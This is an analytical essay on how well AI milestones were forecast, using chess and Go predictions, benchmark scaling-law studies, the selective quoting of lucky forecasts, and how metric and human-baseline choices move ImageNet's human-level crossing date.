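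Because of this slowdown, a hindcast of AlphaGo depends heavily on which exhibition game it starts from. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a top professional, with a handicap of four stones in March 2012. At Grace's average of one stone a year, a program would play such an opponent on equal terms in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In March 2014, as in March 2013, Crazy Stone, another leading program, won a four-stone game against a top professional and Zen lost one. A line that starts from four stones in 2014 reaches equality in 2018, two years late. But Zen had also won a three-stone game in June 2013, and a line from that game reaches equality in the middle of 2016.

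These games are weak evidence. The British Go Association questions how seriously the professionals took them, and the hardware varied widely. The programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in October 2015, according to computer-go.info. Low spending on computer Go may therefore explain part of the slowdown.

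### Two goals that missed their dates

The 2012 forum discussion also contains a forecast that hardly anyone remembers. A poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* asked how long it would take a program to reach a consistent 7 dan on KGS. When it closed on 13 April 2012, 22 of the 27 voters had chosen an answer of less than two years, or April 2014 at the latest. They had reason to, since Zen had gained three ranks in nineteen months and at that pace would gain the next before the end of 2012. Yet in January 2016 programs could still hold the rank only briefly. By then AlphaGo had already beaten a professional in private, and in 2026 the goal is only of historical interest because programs overtook the best human players long ago.

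Most of these voters, who were following Go a few years before AlphaGo, were too optimistic about a much nearer target, although people now remember Go as the case in which experts were too cautious by a decade. The voters were a small, self-selected group, and the poll didn't define "consistent", so it doesn't establish that Go forecasts in general were too early. But it is an example of how a forecast can drop out of the record. Zen drew little attention when it briefly reached 7 dan, and within weeks DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's win.

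The other, much larger goal comes from Simon's 1960 forecast that by 1980 machines would be capable of any work a man can do. His caveat about jobs in rough surroundings didn't change that date. In 2026 there are still many jobs that no machine can do, so the forecast was off by at least 46 years. Two cases are too few to estimate how often goals miss their expected dates, but they show that both a modest goal and a vast one can.

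### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Companies that train language models face a small-scale version of the forecasting problem. Large models are expensive, so developers train small ones first and extrapolate. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, usually falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. But people want to know how well the large model will do on particular tasks, such as answering science questions.

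Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study whose authors had reported that models improve reliably, and looked at each one separately. Progress on a task counted as predictable if it lay close to the curve

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where x measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, y is its result on the task, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Eighteen of the 46 tasks, or 39%, did so. On the other 28, better text prediction went with worse results, or results rose and then fell, or they were very noisy, or they showed no trend, or they followed an S-shaped curve whose steep part is hard to foresee from its flat beginning.

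These curves are plotted against model quality instead of calendar time, so the 39% isn't a share of milestones that people could have dated. It is still useful because the 46 tasks came from well-known collections, and nobody had picked them for having smooth curves. A reader who saw only the eighteen best graphs would get a very different impression.

The figure also comes from a single experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second group of researchers, and three tasks showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but rose steadily in the other. The two studies gave models different numbers of answers to choose from. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models tested were too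 similar in quality to reveal one. Some apparent stalls may therefore disappear when researchers test a wider range of models.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they trained models in 130 experiments and predicted benchmark scores directly from the amount of computing used in training. On twelve benchmarks, they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing as the models used to fit the curve. Their predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems.

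That is impressive, but Krajewski and colleagues chose the twelve because they were popular, and they fitted the curves without any run that scored less than five points above random guessing. Leaving out such runs is sensible because they are noisy, but it also removes the flat stretch before a task begins to improve, when a forecaster would most like to know how long the stretch will last. Their result seems compatible with the 39%. One can often extrapolate a popular task some way ahead once it is clearly improving, but the result doesn't establish how many tasks are in that position. Some researchers deliberately look for predictable tasks, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) mentions methods that group tasks to isolate them. These methods are useful to a developer, as long as nobody quotes their accuracy as if it applied to every task.

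An irregular curve can still be predictable. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 66 tasks, including some where performance levelled off or fell as models grew. They trained a neural network on the histories of many models and had it continue each series, instead of choosing a formula. Its average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. Choosing better metrics also helps, though *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the literature that this reduces the irregularity without removing it.

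A small error in a predicted score can produce a large error in the predicted date, because the date error is the score error divided by the rate of progress. A two-point error shifts the date by six months if a benchmark gains four points a year, but by four years if it gains half a point a year. Dates are therefore hardest to predict where progress is slow, which is also where people are most likely to stop measuring.

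### What a flat curve can mean

A flat curve does not necessarily mean that a forecast failed. Often there was no forecast, and Ott and colleagues give three explanations for a curve that levels off: the technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest, or scores may have reached the test's ceiling. Only the first means that progress stalled.

When researchers lose interest in a problem, it can look as if they tried and failed to make progress. Grace plotted the best results on a set of staff-scheduling problems and found several flat lines. For most of these, only two groups had published a result, and the later one happened to be worse. She thought this was hardly better evidence of slow progress than a single result would be. In other cases, researchers have moved to a harder version of the test and continued to make progress on it.

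Faults in a benchmark can keep the highest achievable score below 100%. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its automatic checks rejected working solutions on many of the tasks that models often failed. A forecaster who expected scores to approach 100% would have been wrong about the scores, even if they were right about the models' abilities.

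The available data don't separate these explanations well. Ott and colleagues tracked each benchmark year by year, but put benchmarks with no new results in the same category as those with new results that set no record. People may have stopped trying on the first kind, whereas they tried and didn't improve on the second. Until someone checks the 378 flat curves individually, it would be wrong to call them failures of AI progress.

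Many stalls have also ended. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that, with important exceptions, the best vision and language programs tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. That year the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates for programs transcribing conversation were approaching a limit of 20–50%. As far as one can tell from Grace's survey, both described the record accurately. But within three years a program had passed the measured human score on ImageNet, and speech recognition error rates have since fallen far below Moore's range.

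So the stalls don't prove that the goals were out of reach. But anyone who had extended Davis's or Moore's plateau would still have predicted the crossing much too late or ruled it out. The 241 curves that went flat and then rose sharply are the same kind of case. They are harder to explain away than the 378 because the later rise proves that progress beyond the plateau was possible, though not that anyone was trying hard during the flat years. If no one was, a forecaster who knew this might have expected a jump once serious effort began, but would still have had to guess when.

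## How a correct forecast can be picked out afterwards

If enough people guess enough different years for an event, somebody will be close whether or not anyone knew anything, and that person is easy to find afterwards. Many people guessed when a computer would beat the best human players at chess and Go, and a few came very close. Writers now quote those few as examples of foresight, though they may have been lucky.

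### How often somebody is close by luck

Suppose n people each name a year, independently of one another, and each has a probability p of coming within a year of the crossing. They all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them is close is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 43 people each pick a year at random from the 41 years from 1990 to 2030, and the crossing comes in 1997. If 1996, 1997 and 1998 all count as close, each person has a 3 in 41 chance of being close, or about 7%. The chance that at least one person is close is then 96%, and on average three are. With only five people, the chance falls to 32%. Even if only the exact year counts, the chance that at least one of the 43 is right is 65%.

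A close forecast from such a crowd is therefore almost no evidence that anyone in it could forecast, though it is slightly better evidence about the person who made it. Suppose one of the 43 is an expert whose forecasts fall within a year of the event half the time, and the other 42 are guessing. About three of the guessers will be close, so a historian who picks out someone who was close has only a 14% chance of finding the expert. She would have learned much more by choosing one forecaster before the event and checking only that forecast, because a guesser comes within a year only 7% of the time.

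A lucky guess is more likely to count as correct when more than one event could count as machines overtaking humans. In chess, Deep Blue won its match in 1997, but according to AI Impacts, the best machine rating didn't pass the best human rating until 2006. If a forecast within a year of either date counts as correct, six of the 41 years qualify, and five people guessing at random have a 55% chance of producing at least one correct forecast.

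Real forecasts are neither independent nor evenly spread. Forecasters read the same papers, talk to each other and favor round numbers, so 43 of them may make far fewer than 43 independent guesses. Since nobody knows how many independent guesses a real group contains, the 96% is best read as a warning about how easily luck can produce a success.

### Forty-three answers in Edmonton

The number 43 comes from a real poll at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. David Levy, an international master who had helped organise computer chess events since the early 1970s, and the computer scientist Monty Newborn published the predictions in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. One reader summarised them in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps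 and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on an internet newsgroup for chess players.

The mean of the answers that gave a year was 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's win, and the median looked to be about 2000. At least one person had answered "never", which can't be averaged, so the mean makes the group look more optimistic than it was.

The summary names five of the 43. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was then building Deep Blue's predecessor, said 1994, and Larry Kaufman said 1995. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, said 2000, Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said never. None of the five came within a year of 1997, though others in the group probably did. If about half of the 43 chose years spread evenly from 1990 to 2000, five or six would have chosen 1996, 1997 or 1998. A journalist in 1997 could have found several people from this one conference who had forecast the date closely, or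 could have quoted Cahlander as an expert who was surprised.

When one person has made several forecasts, a later writer can quote whichever proved most accurate. In 1989 Hyatt's date was 2000, but by March 1993 he had moved it to somewhere between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on the isolated passed pawn, and his program still could not tell when it would win the game and when it would be a weakness. He thought that general rules for judging such features would take programs past masters but not past Kasparov. Hyatt was an expert who had learned more about the problem and had considered reasons for the change, yet his new forecast was at least ten years less accurate. Someone who wants to show that programmers foresaw Deep Blue's victory can quote his 1989 forecast, which was three years out.

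Others in the 1993 discussion were partly right. Don Wedding asked whether the question meant a single game or a match, and answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue in February 1996, so the first date was exactly right, but the second was 23 years too late. Paul Hsieh guessed that a program would beat the champion in "1996 or so", which was one year early, and in the same message offered to bet that the program would not be Deep Blue.

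In 1985 Steven Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a rating of 2400, senior master level in the United States, by the end of 1990. He won with about a year to spare. Instead of collecting, he bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion status by the end of 1995, and lost. On its own, his first bet would look like evidence of good judgment about computer chess.

The record of a forecast is sometimes uncertain. In early 1989, a New Zealand newspaper column, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, reported that the computer chess researcher Hans Berliner expected a machine stronger than Kasparov within three years. A few weeks later, *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) gave his figure as four years. Both versions were too early, by five and four years respectively, but when two versions of a forecast fall on either side of the event, a writer can choose the one that fits.

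Writers also pick out forecasts because they failed. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov, the world champion, whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), an article by the program's builders, opens with the journalist's question and Kasparov's answer. In 1989 an interviewer asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion, and he replied "Ridiculous!", according to Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. These quotations are accurate and worth recording, but writers repeat them because a machine proved him wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often grandmasters misjudged computers.

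### David Levy's record

Levy made the best-known correct chess forecasts, partly because he has written about his own record. In February 2016, in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he wrote that most of his public predictions had been "spot on". His first example was his 1968 bet, made when he was Scottish champion, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won that bet, which was for £500, more than half his annual salary, and a further bet covering another five years. His third example was an article that he said had named 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against a reigning world champion.

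That article is *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, which the dblp bibliography lists under 1986 in a computer chess journal. Levy plotted the ratings that programs had achieved against humans by year and fitted a straight line. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), recorded in 2005, he also gave the line's predicted date as 1997 and called the prediction "spot on".

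The 1993 summary of his book gives a different year. According to Phelps and Whitley, the graph used ratings from 1967 to 1985 and projected that a program would reach world champion level in 1994. Levy may have misremembered the date to match the outcome, as people tend to do in laboratory studies. But the summary may misreport the graph, or the article may have given two dates, since reaching a champion's level and first winning a match against one are different events. Only the 1986 article and the 1991 book can settle this, and it would be unfair to conclude anything about Levy's memory until someone compares them with the later accounts.

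The forecast would not have been bad in either case, as its error is zero if the line gave 1997 and three years if it gave 1994. But Levy himself did not rely on it, which matters more for forecastability. Three years after drawing the line, he predicted 2014 in the Edmonton poll, seventeen years too late. Both dates appeared in the first chapter of the 1991 book, so a reader who wanted to know when a computer would beat Kasparov had two answers from Levy, twenty years apart.

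His other statements were just as mixed. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, a blog post about a 1979 interview with him, quotes his 1973 view that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". By the time of the interview he was sure that there would be one eventually. In late 1989 he correctly expected to lose his own match against Deep Thought 4–0. Before Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue, in February 1996, he told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and that he would stake his life on it, but Kasparov lost the opening game.

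Levy did not expect Deep Blue to win the 1997 rematch either. He told the Computer History Museum that he had not thought IBM could make the necessary leap in a year and a quarter, because over many years he had watched people predict progress "faster than it came". That was a reasonable lesson to draw from the record, but it led him to doubt his own line just before, by his account, it proved exactly right.

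Levy's experience makes trend extrapolation look rather good and expert judgment look poor. But it is one extrapolation by one person, and it became memorable because of how it turned out. A fair test would need every extrapolation of chess ratings published before 1997, including those that gave 1985 or 2020. Shortly after the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of chess predictions to see who had been almost right and by how much. A full list of such predictions is useful when read in full, but reading only the most accurate ones is a way of finding lucky guesses.

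### Six dates for Go

There seems to be no equivalent of the Edmonton poll for Go, so writers have had to collect forecasts one at a time. The forecasts they quote differ by twenty years. The errors in the table use March 2016 as the date the milestone was reached. Where a forecaster gave a deadline, the error is measured from the last year the deadline allowed.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date named | Error in years | Basis |
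|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1990s onwards | About 2035 | −19 | Judgment |
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | −1 | Faster hardware for brute-force search |
| Yamashita | 2011 | About 2015 | +1 | Trend extrapolation |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | −8 | Judgment |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | −8 | Trend extrapolation |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 | −4 | Judgment |

Two of the six forecasts are within a year of the actual date. If six people picked years at random between 2012 and 2036, at least one of them would be that close 54% of the time. The table could also include many more forecasts. In July 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes this from a later magazine article about how well programs were doing. Adding that forecast would make the experts look much worse, although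 a newspaper's remark from 1997 has little bearing on what specialists thought in 2014.

Hsu's forecast is the most instructive because he explained it in detail. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he wrote that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years by using Deep Blue's method of searching as many positions as possible. He expected a modern chip to be over 100 times as fast as Deep Blue. Combining 480 of these chips would give another factor of 100, and ten years of hardware improvements would give a third factor of 100. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and could search Go as deeply as Deep Blue had searched chess. He admitted that the leading Go programmers all dismissed brute force.

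Hsu's date was right, but AlphaGo used a different method from the one he had planned. It learned from human games and from playing against itself, and it used neural networks to choose promising moves and judge positions. In its 2016 announcement, Google DeepMind contrasted this approach with traditional methods that build a search tree over all possible positions. According to DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu had planned for a machine that would examine vastly more than Deep Blue.

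Hsu's forecast was a success for someone who only needed the date. It is much weaker as evidence that people can calculate such dates, because his calculation concerned a machine that had nothing to do with the result. Hsu's argument gives no reason to think that his own machine would have been ready by 2017 if DeepMind had chosen another problem in 2014. He was right that more computing power would help, though. Tests in October 2015 showed that AlphaGo was much stronger when it used more processors.

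The forecast's reputation also changed with the outcome. In March 2014 a *Wired* reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought his caution wise and pointed out that Hsu had made a similar forecast in 2007. Hsu's forecast was then an example of why not to trust such dates, since seven of its ten years had passed without a machine champion, but two years later it was one of the best on record.

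By his own account, Levy's date of 2035 was wrong because he did not see how programmers could extract the knowledge they needed from strong Go players, who often can't explain why one position is better than another. In HuffPost he admitted his mistake and wrote that he had failed to allow for Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go. His earlier prediction that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994 was correct but not difficult.

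### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

In early 2016 two close observers of AI progress read these forecasts in opposite ways. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who later scored his own predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), argued that AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than DeepMind had suggested. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, and thought that claims that success was ten years away rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and took this as a warning about how fast AI might advance.

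Brundage offered several counterexamples. Well before the announcement, he and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. At a conference in 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, who had led work that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said at most five years. Another researcher described a gathering of game AI experts who broadly agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years, which was one year too early.

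These examples refute any claim that everyone expected a long wait, but they don't establish what most experts expected, because Brundage also collected them after learning the result. Bowling's estimate comes from a conversation that Brundage reported after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. The experts at the gathering agreed that money would help, but that isn't a forecast of when anyone would spend it. Quoting only Bowling is cherry-picking if quoting only Coulom is, and without a list of Go researchers and their forecasts, neither side can say which view was typical.

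Brundage's second argument was that the few people who had extrapolated the trend "weren't that far off", and his example was Yamashita's forecast. Yamashita's trend line started during Zen's fast climb on the KGS server. Extending the yearly ranks in *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, 1 dan in 2009 and 5 dan in 2012, gives 9 dan, the server's highest rank, in 2015. But progress then slowed, and Brundage accepted that Yamashita would probably have adjusted his forecast had he repeated the exercise in early 2015. The forecast came out nearly right because AlphaGo made up the lost ground in one step, so a forecaster who had updated the line as progress slowed would have done worse.

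Another published extrapolation gave a later date. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published two years before the match, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the human champion "in about a decade". Bostrom's figure is close to the ten years or more that Brundage doubted earlier extrapolations would have given, though Brundage said he had not examined this closely.

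Even so, Yudkowsky's figure of at least a decade looks too high. AlphaGo's success in 2016 was that far ahead of trend only if the trend pointed to 2026 or later. Bostrom's line pointed to about 2024, Yamashita's to 2015, and lines drawn today through the handicap games of 2013 and 2014 point to between 2016 and 2018. Yudkowsky attributed the observation to AlphaGo's creators, but they had written only that people thought the feat was at least a decade away, which describes expectations rather than the trend.

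The weaker claim that AlphaGo was a large jump has better support. Brundage's post quotes the president of the British Go Association calling it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Lee (2016) reviewed matches between humans and Go programs to demonstrate the "massive barrier" rival programs would have to overcome to match AlphaGo. Eleven programs from seven countries took part in the events he reviewed, so AlphaGo was not merely ahead of one or two weak programs.

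Brundage replied that one should adjust for resources before calling a jump surprising. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more computing power than earlier Go programs, and more hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. He suggested that if the same project had started ten or twenty years later, a program might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in a single step. On this view, forecasters could learn little about what a large team could do from the trend for small teams with small computers.

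That seems to explain the jump correctly, but it is less helpful for defending forecastability. In 2012, someone trying to predict the date of the crossing would have had to predict the investment as well as its effect. Adjusting the trend for DeepMind's resources is easy once you know that DeepMind spent them. Brundage himself allowed that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", and the evidence supports about that much, since published extrapolations were between one year too early and eight years too late.

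By late February 2016 much more was known, and forecasting had become easier. Brundage took DeepMind's data on how AlphaGo's rating rose with extra hardware and extended the trend to the thinking time it would have against Lee Sedol. The projected rating was roughly Lee's level, and Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. He published the forecast before the match, so he can't have chosen it with the result in mind, though he made it only weeks ahead rather than years.

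### Collections of famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh analysed five past AI forecasts in depth: the optimism of the 1956 Dartmouth conference where the field got its name, the criticisms of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and Steve Omohundro's argument about the drives that advanced AI systems would have.

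Choosing five famous forecasts could exaggerate experts' overconfidence, because forecasts become famous partly because of how they turned out. The Dartmouth organisers hoped for significant progress in one summer, and people still quote them because the work took decades. A less ambitious proposal would have been more accurate, but people would have been less likely to remember it.

Using five famous cases is partly defensible because the paper's main purpose was to demonstrate ways of analysing a forecast, such as identifying its hidden assumptions, and a demonstration does not need a random sample. However, Armstrong and his co-authors also drew general lessons, including that experts tend to be overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. The cases can illustrate these claims but can't show how often they hold. The paper had broader evidence about the reliability of predicted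 dates.

The database behind Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) contained 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. If forecasters from the 1950s to the 2010s kept naming a date about twenty years away, the date probably had little to do with the state of AI when they wrote.

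A collection of this size is clearly better than five famous cases, though Muehlhauser's doubts about how people gathered such forecasts apply to it too. But human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so nobody could have chosen forecasts for being right about its date, only for having already failed.

That protection ends once people agree that human-level AI has arrived. If the 95 dates were scattered at random over a century and the event fell well inside it, the chance that at least one date lay within a year of the event would be 94%. Someone will then be able to find a person in the database who had named the right year, perhaps decades ahead. Armstrong and Sotala's work would still be useful then because it preserves the other forecasts.

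### What one striking success is worth

A correct forecast may be luck. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgment.

A sensible forecaster who gets an exciting but unreliable hint combines it with what usually happens and makes a moderate forecast, while a worse forecaster takes the hint at face value and makes an extreme one. Most extreme forecasts fail, but when something extreme does happen, the people who predicted it will mostly be those who overreact to hints.

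Suppose that 90 of 100 AI milestones are crossed in the year everyone expects and the other ten are crossed a decade early. A careful forecaster who always names the expected year is right 90 times but never predicts a surprise. A reckless one picks 30 milestones at random, says that each will come a decade early, and names the expected year for the other 70. On average, he is right about three of the 30 and wrong about 27, and he is right about 63 of the 70, for a total of 66. His record is much worse than the careful forecaster's, but only he can say that he predicted three breakthroughs that came a decade early.

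Denrell and Fang found the pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of professional economic forecasters. In the survey, economists who had correctly called more extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. But a successful bold forecast can also come from better information, since someone who knows much more than everyone else will make extreme forecasts and usually be right. The pattern depends on how many forecasters have such information compared with how many overreact, and nobody has measured this for AI milestones.

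The only way to tell these two kinds of forecaster apart is to look at their other forecasts. Hsu disagreed with the leading Go programmers in 2007, and the date he gave turned out well. His only other forecast discussed here, 1994 for chess, was three years early and concerned a machine he was helping to build. Levy was right about his bets, possibly right to the year with his line, and badly wrong about Go. Yamashita has one famous extrapolation. These forecasts are not a complete record for any of the three, so their successes are little help in deciding whose date to trust next time.

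## How the choice of metric, human baseline and period moves the crossing date

A forecast's error depends on the crossing date, which for an AI milestone often depends on how one chooses to measure it. Suppose someone predicted in 2012 that machines would match people on ImageNet in 2018. By the usual account, a program did so in 2015, so the forecast was three years too late. By a later and more careful measurement, machines matched people between 2020 and 2022, so the same forecast was two to four years too early.

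Anyone who studies a milestone afterwards has to choose a score, a human baseline (the measured human score that a system must match to count as human-level) and a year to start the trend from. ImageNet researchers have used at least four scores. With three baselines and three start years, that makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, or 72 if the analyst can also choose between a straight line and a curve. Each combination can give a different crossing year, although changing the baseline moves only the level the trend line has to reach and leaves the line itself the same.

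She can get a misleading result without trying all 36. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that even a single analysis, run in good faith, can mislead if the researcher chose it after seeing the data and would have chosen another had the data looked different. A researcher who knows that the crossing came in 2015 may find it natural to start the trend in a year that makes 2015 look expected, and may never notice that she would have chosen a different starting year if the crossing had come in 2019.

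### Twelve dates from four contests

The first four ImageNet contests are enough to show the effect. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports lowest error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012 and 11.7% in 2013. The 15.3% that people usually quote for AlexNet in 2012 is for a version trained on extra pictures, so a historian also has to choose between the two 2012 figures. The paper gives two human error rates that a historian might use, 5.1% for one trained person and 2.4% for two people's combined answers.

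The table shows how many years after the 2013 contest each trend reaches each human figure, counting the contests as a year apart.

| Contests used | Shape of trend | Years to reach 5.1% | Years to reach 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | Straight line | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2010–2013 | Constant percentage decline | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 2011–2013 | Straight line | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2011–2013 | Constant percentage decline | 2.1 | 4.0 |
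| 2012–2013 | Straight line | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2012–2013 | Constant percentage decline | 2.5 | 4.7 |

A program passed 5.1% error a little over a year after the 2013 contest. An analyst who wants to show that the date was predictable can fit a straight line to the results of the four contests through 2013 and get the date almost exactly right. Another can fit a constant percentage decline to the same results and report that the crossing came more than a year and a half ahead of trend. The first could defend the straight line as the simplest choice, and the second could point out that an error rate can't fall below zero. An analyst could also defend starting in 2012, when deep networks arrived, although that leaves only two points.

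### The 5.1% human

The human baseline behind the well-known 2015 crossing date is one person's score. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two trained annotators, who chose five categories for each picture from a list of 1,000 shown beside it, with 13 example pictures for each category. The first practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

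Even for the first annotator, 5.1% is only an estimate. It represents about 77 mistakes in 1,500 pictures, so the person's true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The system built by He and colleagues had an error rate of 4.94%, which is 0.16 percentage points lower, and testing the annotator on another 1,500 pictures might easily have reversed the order.

Kaiming He and colleagues compared their result with the "reported human-level performance", but Microsoft, their employer, announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the contest's objects. One annotator's results are weak support for so broad a claim. The 4.94% error rate came from combining the predictions of several networks. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71%, which did not beat the human figure. AI Impacts dates the crossing by a different system, a single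 network with an error rate of 4.49% that He and others published in December 2015. An analyst who requires a single network could therefore date the crossing up to ten months later.

The choice of person matters much more. AI Impacts asked five untrained people (staff and friends) to try the task, and their error rates ran from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. Russakovsky and colleagues imagined an "optimistic" human who is right whenever either of their two annotators is. On the 204 pictures that both annotators had labelled, this human's error rate was 2.4%, half that of the best program.

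| Score | Human baseline | First crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 error | Weakest of five untrained people (26%) | 2011 |
| Top-5 error | Median untrained person (19%) | 2012 |
| Top-5 error | Second annotator (12.0%) | 2013 |
| Top-5 error | Strongest untrained person (11%) | 2014 |
| Top-5 error | First annotator (5.1%) | 2015 |
| Top-5 error | Either annotator right (2.4%) | After 2015 |
| Multi-label accuracy | Best of five highly trained people | 2020–2022 |
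| Multi-label accuracy, objects only | Best of five highly trained people | Not by May 2022 |

The samples behind these figures differ, and the untrained people had no time limit, so some of the dates could shift by a year. The last two rows use a different score, which researchers introduced because top-5 error has a serious flaw.

### Measuring people and machines again

Top-5 error allows a program five guesses. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that can recognise a turtle but can't tell one kind from another can list all five and be marked correct. Top-1 scoring, which allows only one guess, can mark a correct answer wrong when a picture shows several things, because ImageNet accepts only one label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that top-1 accuracy fell by more than ten points on such pictures. For nearly a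 third of them, the official label did not name what human judges considered the main object.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, therefore measured people and machines again with multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess and counts it as correct if it names anything in the picture. Three of the researchers first spent three months checking every answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 pictures. Five of them then trained on the categories and labelled 2,000 pictures, half from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of them had gathered in nearly the same way.

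On the original pictures, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. All five beat the models of early 2015, by three to nine points, so by this measure no machine had matched even the weakest of them when He and colleagues published. Shankar and colleagues concluded that only the latest models, from 2020, were on par with their best labeller. That conclusion is a little generous to the models, since the best one they tested scored 95.5% against the labeller's 97.3%, a statistically significant difference.

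Two years later, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) compared two newer models with the same person on the same 1,000 original pictures, after correcting more of the labels. The models scored 97.8% and 98.6%, and the person scored 97.4%. The crossing on this measure therefore falls between 2020 and 2022, five to seven years after the famous 2015 crossing.

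The better model's lead over the person came entirely from pictures of animals. On the roughly 590 pictures of objects, the person still scored higher, 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one picture. About 40% of one model's remaining mistakes would also look obviously wrong to a person who knew the categories. On the new pictures in ImageNetV2, the five people had done about as well as before, while the best model of 2020 fell to 89.6%, below all of them. An analyst who preferred ImageNetV2 would have said in 2020 that the milestone was still some way off.

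The 2015 and 2022 dates could both be right, for people with different amounts of training. The five people were unusually well prepared. They had written a 400-page guide to the categories, taken advice from a dog show judge and spent up to 40 minutes on a single picture, and three of them had seen the test pictures more than half a year earlier. Machines seem to have passed a moderately trained person around 2015 and a specialist several years later. "Human-level" covers both, so a forecast that used the phrase without saying which person it meant can be too late for the first and too early for the second.

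Shankar and colleagues found that top-1 and multi-label accuracy rise together almost linearly across the 72 models, so the choice of metric hardly affected how the models compared. A trend may therefore look just as smooth on either metric while the crossing date moves by years.

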